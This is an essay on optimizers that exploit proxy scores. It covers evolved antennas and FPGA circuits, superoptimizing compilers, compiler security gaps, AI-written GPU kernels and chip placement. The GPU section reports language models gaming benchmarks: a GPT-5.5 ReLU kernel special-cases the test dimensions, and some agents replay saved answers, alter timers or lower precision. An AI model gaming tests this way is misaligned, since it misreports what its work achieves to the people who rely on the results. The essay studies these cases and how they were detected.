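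The first of two performance requirements was gain, which compares the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction with that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. Equal strength is 0 dBic, and every 3 decibels above that doubles the power. The ST5 antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis.

The second was the voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, which measures how much of the signal bounces back at the junction between cable and antenna. A ratio of 1 means nothing bounces back. The limits were 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving, which correspond to losing about 1% and 4% of the power.

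### Two algorithms with different scores

The team used two algorithms. Each designed a single wire arm and copied it three times, turning each copy a further 90 degrees, to make a four-armed antenna.

In the first algorithm, arms could branch. Each candidate was a small program of commands that either added a piece of wire or changed the direction of the next piece. The score, which the algorithm tried to lower, was

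F = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

The VSWR term multiplies the ratios at the two frequencies, after adding a penalty to any ratio above 1.15 for transmitting or 1.25 for receiving. Ratios below 1.1 count as 1.1, so going lower doesn't improve the score. The program checks the gain in directions 5 degrees apart. The gain term starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each decibel by which a direction falls short of 0.5 dBic. The outlier term also starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each direction where the gain is zero or lower.

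The best possible F is therefore 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If an otherwise perfect antenna had a gain of −0.5 dBic in one direction, the gain and outlier terms would both be 1.1, and F would rise to 1.46. The gain target was half a decibel above the requirement to allow for errors in the simulation.

The second algorithm did not allow arms to branch. Twelve numbers gave the positions of the joints in a four-piece arm. The score was the sum of the squared shortfalls below 3 dBic at the two frequencies and did not include VSWR.

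Both algorithms treated the metal surface under the antenna as infinitely large, because the satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and simulating all of it would have been slow. The team then checked designs on a surface with the size and shape of the satellite's top, so a design that worked only on an infinite surface would have failed before anyone built it.

### Manufacturing errors in the score

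The branching algorithm simulated each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and used the worst result as the score, so tolerance of these errors was part of the objective. Sigmund's method similarly scores a structure by the worst of its eroded, intended and dilated versions. Lohn and colleagues describe the random changes only for the branching algorithm.

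They also report that antennas evolved with the random changes tended to work over a wider range of frequencies than antennas evolved without them, although nobody had requested this. They give no figures, but it is plausible that evolving antennas to tolerate manufacturing error would also widen their frequency range. Making an antenna 1% larger has nearly the same effect as using a wavelength 1% shorter, so a design that depends on exact dimensions will often depend on an exact frequency too. The random changes affected angles and radii rather than overall size, so this comparison is only approximate.

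The second algorithm did not measure VSWR. In a 2004 competition entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden say that the best antennas from the two algorithms performed very similarly. This suggests that leaving VSWR out did not make it much worse, but the 2003 paper gives test data only for the branching antenna. The team also built only the best antenna from each algorithm and did not repeat the runs to see how much the results varied.

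### Test results and the hand-designed rival

NASA tested the branching antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues described the antenna as fully compliant with the requirements, although its measured VSWR was slightly over the limits. They attributed the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the VSWR would be within the limits after proper matching.

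A contractor had meanwhile designed an antenna by hand, with four wires wound in a helix. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and prototype, compared with five for the helix, and it needed no phasing circuit. According to the 2004 entry, only the evolved antenna met the mission requirements.

That comparison is a little unfair to the contractor. NASA had also issued a "desired" pattern, with more gain at angles of 80 to 90 degrees, and the mission managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to it. The contractor designed for that pattern, while the first algorithm's score did not include the higher gain targets. In its 2004 entry, the team called both evolved antennas comparable to the helix, but it later reported that both outperformed it (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011, *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology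 5 Mission*).

The branching antenna was also slightly difficult to make without automated wire-forming and soldering machines. The random changes in the simulation measured how much small errors would hurt performance, but not how hard they would be to avoid. Ease of manufacture probably drifted, since unbranched arms performed about as well.

The program that described the branching antenna was also needlessly long, with sequences of up to a dozen rotation commands where two would have been enough. The score depended only on the shape of the wire, so nothing favored a short, readable program.

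### A new orbit

While the antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA switched the mission to a much lower orbit. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic at angles from 0 to 40 degrees.

The four-armed antenna could not meet this requirement. Its symmetry makes the signals from the four arms cancel along the axis, so every design in the search space had almost no gain straight ahead, and a longer search could not have helped. The original score did not include gain in that direction.

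The team switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely enough. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so in the new score the team replaced the outlier term with a penalty for gain that varied around the antenna. They had a prototype of the new antenna within a month. It flew on March 22, 2006, and worked throughout the mission.

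Each satellite carries two antennas. In tests on a model of the satellite, two helical antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one helical and one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%.

Linden and colleagues also evolved an antenna for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite. The specification limited side lobes, which are beams in unwanted directions, but the score did not measure them. It rewarded high gain straight ahead and at 20 degrees to the side. This also shrank the side lobes, because an antenna has a fixed amount of power to radiate, and sending more of it forward leaves less for other directions.

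The evidence comes from a heavily filtered sample. The team began with about 150 runs, continued with the best 23 designs, and built the one that exceeded the specification. But most of the 23 very nearly met it, and laboratory measurements of the finished antenna largely agreed with the simulation.

### A circuit fitted to one chip

The antenna algorithms could exploit only what was in their simulator. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, instead scored every candidate on a real chip in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose connections and logic a computer can rewrite. Each candidate was a list of 1,800 bits that configured 100 of the chip's cells.

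The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson did not give it a clock, which would have made the task easy by letting the circuit time each wave. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to measure. The score was based on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, over five half-second bursts of each.

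After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Only 32 cells contributed to the result. Some had no path of connections to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit work less well. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analog property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

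The circuit handled frequencies not tested during the evolutionary run well. Its output was steady at one level for every tone Thompson tried above about 4.5 kHz, and at the other level below about 1.6 kHz. It tolerated temperature changes less well. The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the two tones.

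Temperature changes shifted the frequency at which the output switched, and the circuit failed only when that frequency reached one of the test tones. The wide gap between the switching frequency and the test tones, which the score did not require, therefore protected the circuit from moderate temperature changes.

Thompson also loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position. After 100 more generations, he moved the population back, and again the best circuit got worse while a different one was perfect. Near-perfect circuits were easy to find in either place, but he does not report one that was perfect in both. The original circuit performed worse on another chip of the same model.

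In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) repeated this kind of experiment on a modern chip. They evolved an oscillator to produce a set number of pulses per second, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The oscillator recovered when the chip cooled.

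They had also designed a simple oscillator by hand, and it worked on all four chips, at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. This suggests that ordinary differences between chips were small and that the evolved circuit was unusually sensitive to them. But the hand-designed oscillator had no target frequency to match, so its task was much easier.

The evolved oscillator was unsteady even on its own chip, with its output straying from the target by up to 100 pulses per second. The score was based on the number of pulses in a single second, so it did not distinguish evenly spaced pulses from irregular ones.

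### Oscillators that used the laboratory

In other experiments, evolved circuits exploited the scoring method more directly. In *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs study, circuits met their target by oscillating at a multiple of the requested frequency. A fast oscillation can look like a slower one when it is measured at intervals. These circuits were also sensitive to temperature and to the particular chip.

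Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to work with. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The ratio rewarded a steady frequency, but the readings covered only 2 milliseconds.

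Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the oscillators' frequency by up to 30%.

Some other circuits scored well without being the stable oscillators the experimenters wanted. Bird and Layzell found that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. They were in effect radio receivers, with the copper tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

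Earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after being reloaded, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

The radio is a case of trade, because picking up an outside signal raised the score of a circuit that could not oscillate by itself. Dependence on the soldering iron looks more like drift. The iron was presumably plugged in whenever the program tested those circuits, so a circuit that needed it scored no worse than one that didn't. Drela's explanation for bad airfoils may also apply here, since there are many ways for a circuit to depend on its surroundings and only one way to be independent of them.

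### When a population favors tolerant designs

An evolutionary algorithm can sometimes favor designs that tolerate changes, even if the score does not measure tolerance. A design's line continues only if some of its offspring work, and most offspring carry mutations, so designs that still work after a mutation leave more descendants.

Suppose ten designs have the same score. One of them, the hub, has nine harmless mutations, each of which turns it into one of the other nine. Each of those nine has a single harmless mutation, which turns it back into the hub. Any other mutation is fatal. A single design that wandered at random among the ten would spend a tenth of its time as the hub. In a large population that keeps mutating, the hub settles at a quarter of the population, because more of the hub's offspring survive. The average member then has 3 harmless mutations, compared with 1.8 if all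 ten designs were equally common.

Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Martijn Huynen published the general result in 1999. A matrix of zeros and ones records which designs are one mutation apart, and the average number of harmless mutations approaches the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 3 here. The effect requires the population size multiplied by the mutation rate to be well above 1. Thompson's experiment easily meets that condition, with 50 circuits and an average of 2.7 mutations each.

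Thompson says this tendency can help circuits keep working after certain hardware faults. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, likewise say that the incremental nature of evolution may produce fault tolerance without anyone asking for it.

But tolerance to mutations helps with other disturbances only if they have similar effects. A mutation that moves a joint in a wire antenna resembles a manufacturing error, but one that changes a single configuration bit on a chip is more like a broken cell than a rise in temperature, which alters every cell a little. This may be why Thompson's circuit was still sensitive to temperature.

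A population can also become more tolerant of mutations because fewer cells affect the output, even if the cells that remain are as delicate as before. Thompson thinks this may be why his circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells.

Finally, a higher score can outweigh the advantage of tolerating mutations. A fragile design might have 10% more offspring than a tolerant one but lose 30% of them to mutations, while the tolerant design loses 15%. Then 85 of the tolerant design's 100 offspring survive, compared with 77 of the fragile design's 110. If mutations are a tenth as common, the fragile design has about 107 survivors and the tolerant one about 98, so the fragile design takes over. Engineers who pick the single highest scorer at the end of a run may also pass over more tolerant designs in the same population. Drela's and Sigmund's programs improved one design at a time, so this kind of selection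 did not operate in them.

### Testing under more conditions

As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later built equipment for this, the Evolvatron, and described it in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). Like the random changes to the ST5 antenna, this makes tolerance part of the score instead of an unmeasured quality. Thompson warned in 1996 that the approach was not certain to work, because nobody can test every combination of conditions.

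Another option is to run the search again when conditions change. The ST5 team did this for the new orbit. Thompson's population adapted to its new position on the chip in 100 generations. At five seconds per circuit, that takes about seven hours. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a proposal for spacecraft electronics that would redesign themselves in place under extreme temperatures. Rerunning the search would be a poor solution for a mass-produced chip, since every copy would need its own run.

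According to Whitley and colleagues, most evolved circuits now come from simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on any copy of a device. A simulator that leaves out the quirks of individual chips also prevents the search from relying on them. The search can still exploit the simulator's own errors, as it did with checkerboards, but testing one real copy has a good chance of exposing those errors. Such a test would not have exposed the weakness of Thompson's circuit, which worked perfectly on the chip where it evolved.

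## Superoptimizing compilers: proved equivalence and what the proof leaves out

Nobody could have tested Thompson's circuit on every chip at every temperature. Short computer programs are easier to check because they normally give the same output whenever they get the same input. We can sometimes prove that two programs agree on every input, including untested ones.

A *compiler* translates the code people write into the simple instructions a processor runs, and applies fixed rules to make the code faster. A *superoptimizer* instead searches through sequences of instructions for the shortest or fastest one that computes the same function.

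### The shortest program

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until one matches the original program. One test case was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. On a Motorola 68020 processor, a compiler of the time needed nine instructions for this, a clever programmer could do it in six, and the search found a program with four.

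It uses two storage slots, A and B, and a single bit called the carry, which the processor sets when an addition carries, or a subtraction borrows, past the leftmost bit. A starts with the input x, and B can start with any value.

| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | A = 10, carry 0 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = −10, carry 1 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 |
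| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = 9, carry 1 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −1 |

Massalin's first version checked each candidate with a full logical comparison. It tested about 40 programs per second, which limited it to programs of three instructions. Running candidates on a few test inputs instead let it test 50,000 per second and reach programs of about 12 instructions. Massalin then dropped the logical comparison, read the winning programs by hand, and had yet to find a wrong one.

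The tests for signum used the whole numbers from −1,024 to 1,024, so they did not check the most negative number the processor can store, −2³¹, which becomes zero when doubled. The four instructions still correctly return −1 for this input, but only because the second instruction leaves a carry for the third to use.

### Random edits followed by a proof

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, used both tests and proofs. Their program, STOKE, optimizes code for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, which have far too many instructions for an exhaustive search. It makes random edits instead. An edit can change an instruction's operation or one of its inputs, swap two instructions, or replace or delete an instruction. The score to minimize is

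cost = wrong output bits + penalties for crashes + estimated running time

By default, STOKE runs each candidate program on 32 test inputs and counts the wrong bits and crashes. It keeps any edit that lowers the cost. It can also pass through worse programs to reach better ones, because it keeps an edit that raises the cost by D with probability e^(−0.1 · D). That probability is 37% for a rise of 10 and less than 1% for a rise of 50.

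When a candidate passes every test, a theorem prover looks for a starting state from which the candidate and the original would give different outputs. If it finds one, that state becomes a new test. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is acceptable. The prover could check fewer than 100 candidates per second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs, so the tests filter out most of the bad candidates.

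The best result was for a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE reduced it to 11 instructions, which ran 1.6 times as fast as the GCC compiler's fully optimized output and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. GCC's code did four multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE found a single instruction that does the whole multiplication.

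Counting wrong bits can make a useless program look nearly correct. One benchmark function rounds a number up to the next power of two, so its correct output contains a single 1. A program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test, even though it is never correct. For this function and two similar ones, STOKE failed to build a correct program from scratch, though it could improve a correct one. If STOKE had accepted the program with the best combined score for correctness and speed, it might have chosen a fast program with a few wrong bits.

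### What a longer search cannot change

STOKE requires correct output, so the correctness of its programs is not evidence that unmeasured qualities survive optimization. It does show the advantage of a constraint that covers every case. The prover rejects every program that gives wrong answers, so the search cannot gain speed that way, however long it runs.

Tests alone provide weaker protection than a proof. A program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 has a 97% chance of passing 32 random tests. A longer search tries more programs, so it is more likely to find one that is fast because it mishandles a rare input.

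The proof also holds only if the prover's model of the processor is accurate. STOKE's model assumes that code refers to the stack, an area of working memory, only at fixed distances from a pointer, and it must describe every instruction correctly. One printed result is supposed to multiply and add 32-bit numbers, but its instructions, *pmullw* and *paddw*, work on separate 16-bit pieces. They would calculate 1 × 65,536 as 0 by their standard definitions. This may be only a misprint, but a mistake in the prover's description of those instructions could produce the same error.

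### Correct but less secure

A correct proof may not cover everything the programmer cared about. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes standard optimizations that can remove a program's security protections even though other researchers have proved them correct.

One example is a function that uses a secret key and then overwrites it with zeros, so that an attacker who later reads the memory will not find it. Because the function never reads those zeros, an optimizer can delete the overwriting step without changing any output, which leaves the key in memory.

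In another example, a programmer adds a check for overflow, which happens when a result is too large to store. The C standard leaves the result of some overflows undefined, so a compiler may assume they never happen and delete the check. D'Silva and colleagues point out that such optimizations have created exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. A proof of equivalence doesn't prevent this because it requires the two programs to match only where the standard defines the original's behavior. Schkufza and colleagues say that STOKE's test of equality need not cover undefined behavior.

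In a third example, a programmer writes two branches that do the same amount of arithmetic, so that an observer timing the program can't tell which one ran. The optimizer simplifies one branch more than the other, so their running times differ.

According to D'Silva and colleagues, the proofs miss these losses because they model the program's state but not the machine's. The usual model includes the values of variables and the contents of memory in use, but leaves out time, power consumption and whatever remains in memory after a function has finished.

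In our terms, the optimizer trades these protections away, because erasing a key or checking for overflow takes time. Proving that an optimization preserves security can be much harder than proving that it preserves the output. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) studied the removal of unused writes, such as the zeros that erase a key. A program can efficiently check that the removal leaves the output unchanged, but no program can determine in every case whether the removal has created a new leak. They offer an efficient, approximate method that errs on the side of caution, and they show that several other optimizations are secure whenever they are correct.

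### How often compilers break constant-time code

An attacker can sometimes work out an encryption key by measuring how long a program takes. *Constant-time* code guards against this by running the same instructions and reading the same memory addresses whatever the key is. Suppose a program must choose x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. Ordinary code would use a branch. Constant-time code turns the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and calculates

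(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

A compiler may recognize that this formula makes a choice and replace it with a branch. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compilers make changes like this. They compiled eight encryption libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. They then ran the compiled code with different keys and compared which instructions and memory addresses the processor used.

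Of the 5,716 compiled libraries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. These leaks occurred in five of the eight libraries that were compiled. One was HACL\*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. On two types of processor, three successive versions of LLVM replaced HACL\*'s masks with branches at every optimization level except the lowest.

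These percentages don't show how much software in use is vulnerable. Schneider and colleagues included old compilers and less common processors, and found fewer problems on the most popular ones. They also did not check whether an attacker could exploit each leak. But they may have missed some leaks, because they ran each program only eight times.

Some evidence suggests that stronger optimization does more damage. Schneider and colleagues found more leaks with newer compilers and fewer at the lowest optimization level, although some tests at that level ran out of memory. *Binsec/Rel* (2022) reports that Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, was more likely to break constant-time code at higher optimization levels. But GCC's optimizations tended to remove branches, and newer versions of Clang were not always worse than older ones. The effect presumably depends on whether a compiler treats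 a branch as faster.

### A search space that protects timing

The effect of superoptimization on timing also varies. Massalin's signum program has no branches, so it runs the same four instructions for every input and its timing is constant, although Massalin searched only for a short program. But the shortest program for absolute value tests the number, jumps ahead if it is positive, and otherwise negates it. Massalin had to exclude jumps from the search to get a version without them, and that version was longer, at five instructions.

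*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) used a similar restriction to protect encryption code. Its search starts with a program that has no branches and uses memory only at fixed positions. Each edit either replaces an instruction with another way of doing the same operation or changes the order of operations. The search times both versions on a real processor and keeps the new one if it is no slower.

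Kuepper and colleagues explain that the starting program is constant-time and no edit can change that, so every program the search can reach is constant-time. The search space therefore guarantees this quality however long the search runs, even though the score doesn't measure it.

Even with this restriction, the resulting code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's across ten types of processor. It is unclear how much faster the code from an unrestricted search would have been. Kuepper and colleagues also proved by computer that their checker for the code's output is correct. Their argument about timing is separate and informal, and it assumes that each instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it receives. This is not true of every instruction on every processor.

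### AI-written GPU code, checked only by tests

Proofs of this kind work best for short programs without loops. They are much harder for GPU kernels, the small programs that run an AI system's heavy calculations on graphics processors. A kernel may contain loops and run on thousands of threads. An optimized kernel may also add numbers in a different order from the original, which slightly changes the rounding, so developers can't require identical outputs. Instead, they usually run the kernel on some test inputs and accept small errors.

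KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, asks language models to write kernels that run faster than PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for kernels that language models wrote and repeatedly improved on 200 of these problems. But many of the largest gains came from flaws in the problems, and some invalid kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch. Excluding the flawed problems lowered the average to 1.49 times. Lange and colleagues did not retest the excluded kernels, so the difference doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

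Some kernels passed because of a mistake in the benchmark. *Kevin* (2025) reports that KernelBench ran PyTorch's version immediately before the new kernel, which could then reuse the memory that still held PyTorch's answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the output correctly could pass because the rest was already in memory. Running the new kernel first fixed this.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) tested seven models available in May 2026. One problem was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and did the real calculation otherwise. On the test, this kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

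Zhang and colleagues added tests in which they tripled the inputs, divided them by 100 or reversed their signs. They also switched on a standard hardware setting that makes PyTorch faster at multiplying matrices. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

Most of that drop came from the faster baseline rather than the extra tests. The table shows GPT-5.5's average speedup for two groups of problems.

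| Problems | Original method | One change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (extra tests) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster baseline) | 0.85 |

As with GE's bracket, the apparent improvement depended heavily on the design used for comparison, but some of the models' speedups were real. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a less precise number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 still reached a speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations, even with the extra tests.

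*Kernel Contracts* (2026) recommends testing kernels on input sizes their developers have not seen, because some kernels work only for the sizes in the benchmark. Such tests would not catch the ReLU kernel, which works correctly at every other size. Zhang and colleagues caught it by keeping the input size the same and changing the input values.

### Accuracy and memory use

Because the tests accept small errors, a search can trade accuracy for speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that AI agents most often cheated on its GPU problems by calculating with less precise numbers and converting the result back. This accounted for 259 kernels, or 6.4% of submissions. In all, the benchmark's checks rejected 14.5% of submissions, including kernels that altered the timer or replayed a saved answer.

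A kernel can also lose accuracy without changing its number format. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This needs fewer passes through memory than the safer method, but it subtracts two numbers that may be nearly equal. For values around 1,000 with a variance of 0.01, both numbers are close to a million, where standard 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can erase the variance. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled them.

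Memory use was not part of the original score either, but it often improved. Combining several operations into one kernel avoids storing intermediate results, which can save both time and memory. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single-operation problems, but on only 36% of the problems that involved a whole neural network.

### Whether people can still read the result

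Massalin described the logic of superoptimized programs as "really convoluted" and recommended using them only for small sections, so that the program as a whole stayed maintainable. But optimization can also make code clearer. One of STOKE's benchmarks used an obscure series of bit operations to cycle through three values. GCC translated it literally, while STOKE replaced it with a few simple conditional assignments. Readability had no direct effect on the score, so it could get better or worse.

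Optimized code is more likely to stay readable when the search is over source code instead of processor instructions. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, searched for short sorting routines in processor instructions. In AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 system, language models edit source code, and a human-written automatic evaluator runs and scores each version. The developers used it to improve how Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centers. They chose AlphaEvolve's code over a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

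Searching over source code doesn't guarantee readable results, because source code can still be obscure. The language models probably make the results more readable, because they learned from code that people wrote for each other and tend to propose edits in a similar style.

Readable code also makes cheating easier to find. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut is obvious in the source, where the test's exact dimensions appear next to an instruction to return the input. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the extra tests. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual check confirmed that four were cheating. The researchers then asked for new kernels without revealing the test inputs or dimensions, and the four tricks no longer worked.

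## Chip placement: proxy costs checked against finished layouts

Timing a GPU kernel usually takes seconds, but engineers have to finish a chip layout to find out how fast it will run. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) needed an average of 3.7 hours per layout, and their circuits had fewer than half a million parts, while a modern chip has millions. Placement programs therefore optimize quick estimates. Researchers can finish some of the layouts afterwards to see what happened to the qualities the estimates left out.

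### From a circuit to a layout

Chip designers work with large blocks called *macros*, such as memories, and small elements called *standard cells*, such as logic gates. The circuit's list of *nets* specifies which parts the wires must connect.

A program places the macros first, because they are hard to fit in later. It then places the standard cells around them and builds the clock tree, a network carrying the regular pulse that synchronizes the circuit. Finally, it routes the wires, first roughly (global routing) and then exactly (detailed routing). During these steps it also adds buffers, small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires.

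The usual score is *half-perimeter wirelength*. For each net, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the connection points and adds its width to its height. The score is the sum over all nets. *BBOPlace-Bench* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two nets, whose rectangles are 4 by 5 and 5 by 5, so the total is 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 19. Macro wirelength is a cruder version that ignores the standard cells, so a program can calculate it as soon as it has placed the macros.

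*Congestion* measures how crowded the wires are in each part of the chip. If it is too high, the router may not find room for them all.

A signal's *slack* is its deadline minus its arrival time. Suppose three signals must arrive within 4 nanoseconds and take 3.8, 4.1 and 4.5. Their slacks are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5. The *worst negative slack* is −0.5, and the *total negative slack*, the sum of the negative values, is −0.6. A chip with negative slack has to run at a slower clock speed or it will make errors.

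In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a reinforcement learning method for placing macros, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. The program places macros one at a time, usually starting with the largest. According to Xue and colleagues, it gets no reward until it has placed the last one, and then receives the negative of a weighted sum:

cost = wirelength + λ · congestion + γ · density

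Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ are weights. Neither timing nor power appears in the formula.

### Six placers followed to the end

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, introduced ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits with everything needed to finish their layouts. They ran six placement programs, then completed each layout with OpenROAD, a free set of chip design tools. The table gives macro placement results relative to OpenROAD's own placer, which scores 1 on every measure. Lower scores are better, including for slack, where 1.5 means 50% more negative slack.

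| Placer | Macro wirelength | Final wirelength | Congestion | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.105 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.027 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.099 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.049 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.148 | 0.978 |

WireMask-EA, an evolutionary search, cut macro wirelength by 35%, but its finished layouts had 10% more wire than OpenROAD's. Macro wirelength leaves out standard cells, which make up most of a chip's parts. Half-perimeter wirelength for the whole circuit predicted final wirelength well.

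AutoDMP, which tunes the settings of the placer DREAMPlace, reduced final wirelength by 5%, but total negative slack rose by 54%. MaskPlace, a reinforcement learning method, had by far the worst macro wirelength but the best total negative slack.

These averages cover only eight of the benchmark's 20 circuits, because the other 12 contain no macros. AutoDMP had worse total negative slack than OpenROAD on six of the eight. On one of those six, a processor core called ariane133, it was more than three times as bad. Without that circuit, the average increase would be 30% instead of 54%. MaskPlace's 2% advantage over OpenROAD means little, because it was better on four circuits and worse on four.

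The comparison may also be unfair to the research placers. Wang and colleagues had to convert files between formats, and most of the placers could not enforce a minimum gap between macros, which sometimes caused problems in later steps.

### Less wire, slower signals

The delay on a wire without buffers grows roughly as the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length. Suppose one layout has two wires of length 5, each with a delay of 25, and another has wires of length 1 and 8. The second layout uses 10% less wire, but its longer wire has a delay of 64. If a time-critical signal uses that wire, the chip is slower even though its wirelength score is better.

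A buffer in the middle of the longer wire would split it into two segments with delays of 16 each, for a total of 32 plus the buffer's own delay. But buffers take up space and use power.

Wang and colleagues give both of these explanations for AutoDMP's result on ariane133. They say that minimizing total wirelength can miss the few paths that determine the timing, and that OpenROAD added fewer buffers when it repaired this layout's timing. Fewer buffers would fit the layout's 2% smaller area and 3% lower power. It is less clear why OpenROAD added fewer buffers to a layout that needed them more. The repair step may be partly at fault, not only the placement.

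Path length alone doesn't explain the timing either. The slowest path in ChiPFormer's layout of ariane133 was a third longer than the slowest path in AutoDMP's, but its signal arrived sooner.

Wang and colleagues' data suggest that timing was traded away on ariane133. Among its seven layouts, including OpenROAD's, those with less wire tend to have worse total negative slack. The rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. But for ariane136, the same core with four more macros, the correlation is about zero, as we would expect if timing had drifted.

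### Congestion improves without being scored

In the ChiPBench results, congestion correlates closely with final wirelength. This is weak evidence that congestion improves with wirelength even when it isn't optimized directly, because AutoDMP and simulated annealing both included congestion estimates in their scores, though two other placers did not.

Lee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Chip Placement with Diffusion Models*, trained a neural network on artificial circuits to turn random positions into a layout. As the network generated each layout, they steered it toward low wirelength and no overlaps. On two standard sets of circuits, with the standard cells removed, wirelength was 66% and 60% lower than with the best earlier method, and congestion was 40% and 35% lower.

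*RollPlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly removes a few macros from a layout and puts them back where they would add the least wire. Although wirelength was the only score, its layouts had the lowest estimated congestion on seven of eight circuits.

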